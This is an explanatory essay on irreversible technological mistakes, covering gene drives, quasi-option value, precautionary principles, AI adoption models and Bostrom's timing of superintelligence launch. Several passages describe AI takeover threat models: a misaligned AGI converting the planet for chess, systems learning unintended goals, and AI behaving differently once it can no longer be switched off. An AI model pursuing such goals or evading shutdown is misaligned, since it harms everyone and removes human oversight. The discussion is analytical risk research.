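# Irreversible technological mistakes and who should develop transformative technologies

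## What makes a technological mistake irreversible?

An irreversible technological mistake is the use or release of a technology that does harm no later decision can repair. Most technological mistakes can be corrected. Manufacturers recall cars, regulators withdraw drugs, and engineers learn from bridge collapses. Worry about irreversible mistakes centres on transformative technologies, which are able to change the economy, the climate, human biology or the balance of power worldwide. Examples include stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants can inherit the change. Others are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which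 is AI that far exceeds them.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein begins by noting that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the oil it would have produced in those years is not available then. This sense of the word is too broad to help anyone make decisions.

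### Two conceptions of irreversible loss

Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two narrower ideas in mind. One is a loss of flexibility. Officials who do not yet know how bad an outcome will be have reason to give something up to keep their choices open until they know more. One of his comparisons is to marriage, where a sensible couple takes more care before the wedding if divorce is hard. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so a government that cuts emissions early gives its successors the chance to limit warming if it turns out worse than expected. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open while relevant information arrives.

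The other idea is the loss of something unique. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger mean that neither money nor any other good can replace it, just as an artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river. Sunstein adds that being unique does not make something infinitely valuable, since people spend only some of their money on endangered species.

Loss of flexibility and loss of something unique can each matter without the other. A company that spends its budget on an advertising campaign cannot get the money back, but nothing unique is lost. A dam can destroy a unique valley even when engineers know exactly what it will flood and would learn nothing by waiting. Concern for flexibility also leads to firmer advice, which is to pay a premium to keep options open. Concern for uniqueness implies no particular policy, but it helps decision-makers see what kind of thing they are giving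 up. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applied both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

A step is irreversible if nobody can afterwards restore the earlier state, or an equally good one, without unacceptable sacrifice and in time to prevent the harm. An equally good state is enough because some losses have substitutes. A step still counts as irreversible if repair is possible in principle but would demand too much or come too late. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, similarly allows that a loss can count as irreparable even when people can do something about it, if what they can do is not enough.

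### Why repair fails

All this describes what people lose. It leaves open why they cannot get it back, and there are at least five different reasons.

Physical destruction is the most obvious way a mistake becomes irreversible. Once the last animals of a species die, political will and money can no longer save it.

Technologies that spread by themselves pose a different problem, because an error grows while people are still arguing about it. The standard example is a gene drive, an engineered gene that passes to more than half of an animal's offspring, whereas an ordinary gene variant has a 50 per cent chance of reaching each one. *Global Governing Bodies*, a paper on regulating gene drives in mosquitoes, explains that a drive using the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the ordinary version of the gene, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. The animal then has two copies and passes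 the drive to its offspring, where the process repeats.

A gene drive can start spreading from a very small release. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) write *P* for the chance that a cut ends in copying and *f* for a carrier's reproductive success relative to a wild animal's. A rare drive tends to increase when *f*(1 + *P*) is greater than 1. An ordinary gene has a *P* of zero, so it dwindles if its carriers have a tenth fewer offspring (*f* = 0.9). For a drive with the same *f* and a *P* of 0.5, the product is 1.35, so the drive tends to increase. Most of the drives reported by then had values of *P* between 0.37 and 0.99. In the paper's simulations, the drive nearly always took hold when ten animals carrying it were released into a population of 500. When one animal migrated between populations every two generations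 on average, the drive almost always spread from the first population to another.

Mutations that resist the cutting keep such a drive from taking over completely. This is only partly reassuring, because the drive creates many of those mutations itself, and in typical runs of the models most of the population ended up with one or the other. Noble and colleagues modelled drives that alter a population. They decline to generalise to drives that make a population collapse, because those drives might die out before reaching another population.

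Nobody has yet released gene drive mosquitoes into the wild, according to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). The consortium, which wants to shrink the populations of mosquitoes that carry malaria, hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Because no gene drive is in the wild, governments can still stop the work by ordering it to end. UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* reports that Burkina Faso's authorities suspended Target Malaria's activities in August 2025 and later ended the project.

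Published knowledge also spreads, though only through people. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts newer technologies with nuclear weapons, which require uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can guard. Engineering a virus may require only know-how and modest equipment. Once a laboratory has published a working method for making a pathogen deadlier, the authorities can punish people who use it but cannot make everyone who has read it forget it.

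Social dependence works more slowly. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, used the car as his example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but so many other technologies now depend on it that changing the car means changing them too. This is lock-in, a state that people could physically change but that persists because of interests, dependence or power.

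Concentrated power is the remaining source of irreversibility, and it too produces lock-in. The earlier state may be easy to restore, but those who could restore it do not want to, and nobody else can make them. The Future of Humanity Institute gives the example of AGI. If AGI moved quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the group or nation in control might gain a decisive advantage over all others, and could then leave its mistakes in place for as long as it liked. Not every lock-in is bad. A constitution deliberately constrains later majorities, and Sunstein mentions it as a case where people will make sacrifices to give up flexibility.

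### How irreversible, and how bad

Sunstein suggests that irreversibility is a continuum, depending on how hard it would be to go back, and none of the other sources treats it as all-or-nothing either. With gene drives, it is uncertain how far a release could be undone. In 2014, *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* described a "reversal drive", a second drive that would overwrite the changes made by the first. If necessary, a third could restore the original sequence, apart from some leftover genes for the cutting machinery. In theory, that makes a release reversible. But a later review, *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination*, reports that nobody has adequately tested any genetic method of halting a drive in living animals, and that the best protection is a thorough risk assessment before release. The review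 adds that people who had just watched one genetic intervention go wrong might well refuse another.

Whether a mistake is reversible depends on how long recovery takes as well as how much it costs. A forest that takes two centuries to grow back is permanently lost to the people who lived off it, even if a historian would consider the loss recoverable.

Irreversibility is separate from severity. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but, as Sunstein points out, nobody takes special precautions against it. Irreversibility makes an already serious harm worse, but alone it is a poor guide to how much precaution a step deserves. Whether a harm counts as reversible also depends on whether one is describing individuals or the species. The Future of Humanity Institute notes that pandemics such as smallpox and the Spanish flu killed hundreds of millions of people. Those deaths were final, but humanity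 as a whole recovered.

Every option in a decision can also carry a risk of irreversible loss. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures cited by UA.News. If a gene drive would prevent some of these deaths, a country that waits ten years to be sure it is safe cannot undo the deaths that occur in the meantime. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where a government that moves away from fossil fuels may rely more on nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own. The irreversibility of one option is therefore not enough reason to reject it without examining the alternative.

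### The dilemma of control

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued more broadly that societies tend to learn about a technology's harms too late to control it easily. While the technology is still easy to change, people don't know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", a passage from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. He advised favouring technologies whose errors people can find and correct cheaply.

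The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is less severe in practice than it sounds. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. For example, a novel engine still burns fuel, and chemists understand its emissions. Regulators acted on car pollution only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they still succeeded in making manufacturers reduce it. Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its critics feared. The article attributes about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and cites an estimate that coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

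This record of rules catching up with technology is a strong reply to anyone who thinks control is hopeless. But the article itself says that letting rules lag succeeds only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime. The past successes involved harms that left time for correction. A car stops producing exhaust when its engine is turned off, whereas a gene drive in the wild would continue even after its makers changed their minds. Irreversible steps make the second half of Collingridge's dilemma worse than he described, because control may have become impossible by the time anyone sees the need for it.

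### When one error ends the trials

In the extreme case, a civilisation must decide whether to accept a large benefit that carries some risk of ending that civilisation. The risk researcher Seth Baum calls this the great downside dilemma in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014). He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was penniless and ill, with no other way to pay for a cure, might reconsider. Baum's two main examples are AGI and stratospheric aerosol injection, where he fears termination shock (rapid warming after a large programme suddenly stops).

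With AGI, the danger Baum describes is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. He compares such a system to a genie that grants a wish exactly as spoken, even if the speaker meant something else. An AGI with the goal of excelling at chess might turn the whole planet into a computer for finding better moves, killing everyone in the process without malice. In Baum's account programmers write the goal down, but developers of current systems instil it largely by training, so a system may also learn a different goal from the one they intended.

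Either outcome could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove might therefore qualify without killing anyone. The Future of Humanity Institute illustrates the scale of the loss by quoting the physicist Carl Sagan, who estimated that a steady population would add some 500 trillion people over ten million years.

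Simple expected-value calculations are a poor guide to stakes of this kind. Baum imagines an AGI with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of doubling the population with no fall in the quality of life. The expected number of people is the same with or without the AGI. Baum asks whether humanity should therefore be indifferent, and leaves the question open. One reason to say no is that extinction would be permanent, whereas the population might still double later by some safer route.

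Trial and error works because somebody survives the error and can try again, so it cannot teach people to avoid a mistake that nobody survives. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spinning the cylinder each time, has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds. A player who does survive has a perfect record but still faces a one-in-six risk on the eleventh. The Future of Humanity Institute concludes that neither past frequencies nor experience can guide judgements about unprecedented risks, so those judgements must be partly speculative.

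A fair objection is that airlines and nuclear operators seldom see a disaster, yet learn a lot about disasters from smaller failures. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this experience among the reasons for their safety. How reassuring this is for other technologies depends on whether their small failures resemble the large one. A crack in a turbine blade plausibly resembles the start of a crash. It is much harder to say whether an AI system's misbehaviour while people can still switch it off resembles what it would do once they could not, and a good part of the disagreement about AGI is about this question.

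Humanity has faced a choice of this kind at least once. Baum recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged the chance exceptionally small, added that further work on the subject was highly desirable, and the test went ahead. A small number of people working for one government at war made that decision on behalf of everyone alive. Whether the risk was worth taking, and whether the test could have waited, are separate questions from who should have decided. Someone can accept the physicists' calculation and still object to who made the decision. Only one government had a bomb to test in 1945, but several companies and states are now working towards AGI, so deciding who should develop it also means asking what the others will do if the most careful of them declines.

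## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible step?

Waiting before an irreversible step is worthwhile when decision-makers expect to learn something in the meantime that could change their decision, and when that knowledge is worth more than what they lose by waiting. Economists worked this out in the 1970s while studying plans to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, both reached this result. Henry considered a motorway that would cut through public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces every uncertain future value with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner has no particular dislike of risk.

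### A worked case

Suppose a government can start using a new technology now or one period later. Using it now yields a gain of 1. In the next period the technology is equally likely to turn out good, with a gain of 10, or bad, with a loss of 8. Not using it yields nothing either way.

If use is irreversible, starting now brings a certain gain of 1 and an even chance of either gaining 10 or losing 8, so its expected value is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2. Because this is positive, a conventional cost-benefit analysis would favour going ahead. But if the government waits until it finds out whether the technology is good or bad, it can use a good one and leave a bad one alone. Waiting is then worth half of 10, or 5, which is more than 2 even though the government gives up the certain gain of 1.

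This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the government cannot stop using the technology once it starts. If it could, it would collect 1 now and drop the technology if it proved bad, so starting now would be worth 1 + 5 = 6. The second is that the government will learn whether the technology is bad even if nobody uses it. If only use reveals this, a government that waits knows no more one period later, and the best it can do then is start without knowing, for an average gain of 5 − 4 = 1.

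| | Use cannot be stopped | Use can be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The answer arrives anyway | Start now: 2. Wait: 5. | Start now: 6. Wait: 5. |
| Only use reveals the answer | Start now: 2. Wait: 1. | Start now: 6. Wait: 1. |

Waiting is better in only one of the four cases. It can also be better when the answer arrives anyway and there is a chance *p* that the government will be unable to stop. Starting now is then worth 6 − 4*p*, and waiting is better if *p* is above one in four.

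The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the choice between 2 and 5. If the technology might yield 100 instead of 10, both figures rise by 45 and waiting is still better by 3, because the government gets the benefit whether or not it waits. The choice depends on whether the certain gain from an early start (1) exceeds the expected loss that waiting avoids (4). Enormous promised benefits are therefore no reason to hurry unless delay would forfeit some of them, as it often would. For instance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence includes the deaths that would occur during the delay.

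### What the open choice is worth

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define quasi-option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. In the worked case, this is 5 − 1 = 4, so starting now is worthwhile only if the immediate gain is above 4.

The rule is easy to misapply because, as Traeger (2013) points out in *What's the Option?*, the quasi-option value is only part of what a now-or-never calculation leaves out. Being able to start later has some value even if nobody learns anything, and in the worked case that value is 1. The conventional figure, which is 2 in this case, would therefore have to exceed 4 + 1 = 5 to justify acting now. If the immediate gain were 3.5 instead of 1, the conventional figure would be 4.5, which is more than the quasi-option value of 4 but less than 5, so waiting would still be better.

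A different measure, from the theory of business investment, compares waiting with the best the government could do if it had to commit now, which gives 5 − 2 = 3. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to cost-benefit analysis, calls this kind of difference quasi-option value, so two analysts can correctly report 3 and 4 for the same project, though waiting is better by either measure.

Fisher and Hanemann tried the method on a partly hypothetical case. In the 1970s, a search of a remote mountain range in Mexico had led to the discovery of a wild relative of maize that grows back every year and resists several viruses. They imagined a decision about that land before the discovery, and assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving it would ever pay. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it. The quasi-option value was still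 $328 million, so a developer would have needed to show that building immediately was worth at least that much more than preserving the land for the time being.

The quasi-option value of waiting is not always decisive. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit other countries. The OECD also says that delay gains nothing if nobody can learn what is not yet known.

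The 1974 proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the size of the project. Whether they extend to choices of degree is disputed, and some later theorists concluded that the effect often fails there. In one of their examples, a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, expecting to learn the price can lead the firm to buy more machines, because it could not otherwise take advantage of a high price. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply that several of the supposed failures depend on too narrow a definition of flexibility, and that the genuine ones are probably unimportant in practice. Even on their view, the presumption in favour of learning before committing is strong but has exceptions.

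### Precaution as a legal principle

Governments and campaigners have tried to turn the same intuition into rules, usually under the name of the precautionary principle, but the versions differ a great deal. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, bars them from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". It does not require anyone to act, and it leaves open the objection that a measure costs too much.

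The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in Wisconsin in 1998, goes much further. It covers any activity that threatens harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is irreversible. It calls for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it sets no condition about their cost. It also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

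Sunstein objects that a principle this strong can forbid every option, including inaction. Strict testing of new medicines keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but patients can die while a good drug is still in testing. A regulator who must avoid any activity that threatens harm can neither approve the drug nor hold it back. He thinks people usually find the principle helpful because they are looking at only some of the risks.

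Precaution can also have irreversible effects, as when a country delays a gene drive that might have prevented malaria deaths. On climate policy, the OECD says an analysis has to account for the irreversibility of both the money spent on cutting emissions and the warming itself. In the worked case, even waiting may have irreversible effects.

Sunstein answers his own objection by replacing the general principle with two narrower ones. Under one, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. This principle rests on the loss-of-flexibility conception of irreversibility and is close to a legal statement of quasi-option value. The most regulators should pay depends on how bad the harm might be, how much they expect to learn and what irreversible losses the precaution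 would cause.

Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is for the worst outcomes, and learning plays a smaller part in it. He thinks people often fail to grasp how large the expected loss from an improbable but enormous disaster is. Politicians also have a reason to put off precautions that cost money today and benefit people decades later. When nobody can put a probability on the disaster, it may make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This approach is most plausible when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it does not require an extraordinary sacrifice, and Sunstein does not recommend it as a general rule.

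This answers the objection that precaution forbids everything, because a regulator can compare the losses on both sides and still reach a decision. But it loses most of the simplicity that made the original principle attractive. When both options might end in catastrophe, the regulator must again estimate probabilities. For example, a government that halts an AI project for fear of losing control of it may also be giving up a defence against an engineered pandemic, and it can't use either of Sunstein's principles to settle that choice without judging which danger is greater.

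### Adopting a technology step by step

Governments rarely face a single choice between using a technology everywhere and not using it at all. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly a whole economy should switch to a new technology. They had generative AI in mind.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model has many sectors, each of which uses either an old, safe technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may also have harmful uses that will one day become apparent, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Only some of those sectors can go back to the old technology. Their example of a sector that gets stuck is a school system that has come to rely on chatbots and cannot give them up after finding that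 pupils learn less.

Nobody knows at the outset whether there will be a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, the chance is 20 per cent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance, which falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The estimate falls by the same amount whether many sectors use the technology or none.

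A planner who cares about everyone should switch a sector when

*N* − *O* > *p* × *s* × *L*.

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, *p* is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, *s* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is everything it would lose by being stuck. At the start of the numerical example, *p* is 1 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent, so a sector that switches has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting stuck in the first year.

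As the years pass without a disaster, *p* falls. The new technology also pulls ahead of the old one, which raises the gain on the left. Sectors pass the test in order of potential damage, from lowest to highest, so the best path is gradual, though it tends to accelerate. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old by 2 per cent, the formula implies that the first sectors switch after about 18 years, half have switched after about 35, and all have switched after roughly 40.

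The more surprising result concerns a technology that improves faster still. At 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The reason lies in *L*, which is

*L* = *O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*D* − *N*)/(*r* − *h*).

*D* is the yearly damage, *r* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (4 per cent), and *g* and *h* are the growth rates of the old and the new technology. The first term is the sector's lost output from the old technology. The second is the damage in excess of the new technology's output. When *h* is 2.6 per cent, a net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71. When *h* is 3.8 per cent, the present value is 1/0.002, or 500, so being stuck with a harmful technology is about seven times as bad at the faster growth rate.

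Faster growth raises the benefits too, but the planner still gets most of them after a delay, much as the size of the prize did not affect the result in the worked case. The faster-growing technology overtakes the old one sooner, so the first sectors should adopt it earlier, after about nine years in the example. But after roughly the first two decades, it should be less widely adopted than the slower-growing technology would be.

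This result depends on damage growing with capability and exceeding the technology's output. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage fixed in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth speeds up the best adoption path, and adoption is much quicker overall. If damage is smaller than output, faster growth again favours faster adoption, although some delay can still be worthwhile. Growing damage is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, where a better tool does more harm in the wrong hands. It is less obvious for unemployment, since a more productive technology might also pay for more generous support.

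The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the inputs behind them are hugely uncertain. The model also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, so it cannot represent the explosive growth that some people expect from AGI. And it measures every disaster in lost output, which makes it a poor guide to extinction.

### Why firms move too fast, and what can slow them

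Unregulated firms apply the same test but count only the damage they would bear. A social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that damages democracy, so for that company *D* is small or zero. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms count only the square root of the true damage. Firms in a sector that would do damage worth four times its output then act as though the damage were worth twice its output. With the numbers above, the most dangerous sectors switch after about 30 years, more than a decade too early. The error is smaller for less dangerous sectors, and a sector whose damage would equal its output switches on time.

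Firms may also switch in the wrong order. The sectors that should switch last will switch first if the most harmful uses cost their owners the least.

A tax on using the technology before any disaster can correct this if it equals the expected harm that the firm ignores. For the sector whose damage is four and whose owners count two, the tax would be about 70 per cent of output at the start of the slower-growth case and about 12 per cent after 40 years without a disaster. It can fall because each year without a disaster makes danger seem less likely. In the model, it falls to zero in the long run only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows.

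Setting such a tax for each sector requires a lot of information. A single rate for the whole economy is easier to set, but it delays firms according to the damage they themselves would suffer, so it cannot change the order in which they switch. It works perfectly only if the sectors that would harm others most would also harm their owners most.

Governments can limit the use of a technology in some sectors to change the order in which sectors adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-damage sectors choose freely, while the government bars the others from using the technology until a set date. They prove that if every firm ignores some of the harm it might do, at least one such policy is better than no regulation. Combining limits with a tax is better than either alone. They compare the sandbox to the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI more strictly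 in uses such as critical infrastructure and policing. Regulators still have to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, and the proof does not guarantee that a real government's limits would be an improvement.

### If harms appear only through use

The economist Joshua Gans accepts most of this reasoning but disputes where knowledge comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge arrives with time, which Gans calls "lab learning". He contrasts this with learning by doing, in which people discover a harm only because they are using the technology. In the two-period model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If a tenth of the economy uses it, a real harm has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered.

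When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from use favours going faster, and it can do so even for a planner who expects the technology to do more harm than good at first. Suppose full use yields 1 per period, with a 40 per cent chance that it also does damage of 3. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the planner can stop, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it is safe and yields another 1 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which is better than the 0 from never starting.

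Gans also finds a reason for caution when adoption is irreversible. A planner who is optimistic about the technology should adopt less of it at first than if there were nothing to learn. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise adopt none, may benefit from adopting a little to learn more about it.

His assumption can be applied to the worked case with which this kind of reasoning began. Suppose the government irreversibly adopts a share *x* of the technology now. It gains *x* at once, and 5 on average from the chance that the technology is good. If the technology is bad, the government finds out with probability *x* and is left with a loss of 8*x*. Otherwise it suspects nothing, expands to full use and loses 8. The whole plan is worth

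*x* + 5 − 4(*x*² + 1 − *x*) = 1 + 5*x* − 4*x*².

Full adoption gives 2 and waiting gives 1, as before. Adopting five-eighths of the technology is best and gives about 2.6. Partial adoption is better than either extreme because it yields some information while leaving part of the economy free to stay out.

Which account fits depends on the harm. Gans thinks testing before release works well for medicines and buildings, where the same processes operate inside and outside the laboratory, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread, and they leave learning from early adoption for later work. The disagreement is therefore largely about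 facts, and one can agree with Gans about classroom chatbots and with Acemoglu and Lensman about AI-designed pathogens.

Gans extends his assumption in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), where two rival designs compete and either might prove harmful. He finds that making firms liable for harm afterwards often works better than banning a design beforehand. Sometimes it is even best to put more research into a harmful design until its benefits outweigh the damage. This is partly because the main version of the model caps the harm at twice the gain from a single step of improvement, which excludes any harm that progress could not make up for.

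Whether to wait therefore depends on how much people can learn without large-scale use. If research or a small trial can answer the question, it is usually right to wait before full adoption when the step is irreversible. In the worked case, a tenth-scale trial that answered the question would be worth 0.1 + 5 − 0.4 = 4.7, nearly as much as getting the answer without a trial. Under Gans's assumption that a tenth-scale trial detects a harm only one time in ten, the same trial is worth about 1.5, and a larger one is better.

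Learning by doing also requires that someone can still act on the lesson. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he notes that fears of catastrophe are mostly about AGI rather than the AI of his day. A government that discovers too much misinformation can still pass a law against it. But if the harm is losing control of an AI system, people may discover it too late to act, and then adopting the technology faster in order to learn has no value.

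## What does delay itself cost?

If a life-saving technology is delayed, people it would have saved die before it arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this point to superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects Baum's comparison of risky technologies to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette goes home safely. In his view, humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient might live for several months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. The patient can also wait for a safer method, but may die in the meantime.

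The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

Bostrom's calculations count only people who are alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective also counts people who may come to exist, and he leaves that analysis for later work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

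### The 97 per cent threshold

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

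(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − *x*) · 60 > 40, and *x* would have to be below 33 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent.

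In comments on his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the discussion forum LessWrong, Bostrom warns that it would be highly misleading to conclude that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions. Because it compares launching now with never launching, it also ignores the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

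### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining launch risk each year, while people die from other causes at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year. These are the waits that give people now alive the longest expected lives:

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
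| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves quickly, the safety work is soon done. If it hardly improves at all, people gain too little from waiting to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people discount future years of life by 3 per cent a year, the wait rises to 11.3 years, because the centuries that a successful launch would add count for much less, while the risk of dying soon counts for nearly as much as before. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1 years. Further improvements make little difference,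 because once life after the launch is good enough, the best wait depends on the chance of living to enjoy it.

A large enough gap in quality of life can even reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If life would be twice as good, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 per cent shortens the wait from 6.7 years to 5.7.

People may also value an extra decade more in a short life than in a very long one, which makes them more reluctant to gamble. With a typical allowance for this, a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good, the wait is 8.4 years, after which the launch still has about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

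Bostrom concludes that the best delays are still usually modest after these adjustments. This is reasonable for the case just described, but much less so when safety improves by only 1 per cent a year. At that rate, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best option in the model is to launch at once. Adding a 3 per cent discount rate makes it best to wait 29 years, and also doubling the quality of later life makes it best to launch at once again.

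### A pause just before deployment

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their research, until they run out of easy problems. Bostrom therefore thinks a pause is most useful after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the launch risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI is ready, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months, then 25 per cent a year for one year, and more slowly after that. The risk falls by about 30 per cent in those first months, compared with 23 per cent over the previous five years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it is about 39 per cent when AGI is ready, and the best plan is then to pause for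 1.3 years and launch when the risk is about 20 per cent.

If developers could build AGI immediately, the best policy under the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26 per cent, but the launch would come five years earlier.

The rates in these scenarios are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much safer a finished AGI would become in its first few months. The advice also works only if developers can keep the system under control while they study it, because the model places all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch.

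Another version allows for uncertainty about how dangerous the system is. Researchers test it periodically, and riskier systems are more likely to fail. The best plan is then to let the launch date depend on the results, launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. This learning gives waiting its quasi-option value. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

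Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended. For reasons like these, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

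### A simplified launch rule

A simplified version of the model shows more clearly what drives the answer. It leaves out how long or how good life would be after a successful launch and finds the date that gives the best chance of reaching one.

Let *P* be the transition risk, meaning the one-off chance that launching now would end in catastrophe. It falls continuously at a rate of *r* a year. Let *m* be the background risk, which here is the yearly chance of dying before the launch. The chance of surviving for *t* years and then seeing a successful launch is

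*e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*).

Waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer at a rate of *rP* a year. It also loses people who would have benefited, at a rate of *m*(1 − *P*). The best moment comes when these are equal, which is when

*P* = *m*/(*m* + *r*).

If the risk is already below this level, the best time to launch is now. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with an earlier model that weighs transition risk against background risk in this way. His own model gives the same rule if there is no discounting and the prize is unlimited.

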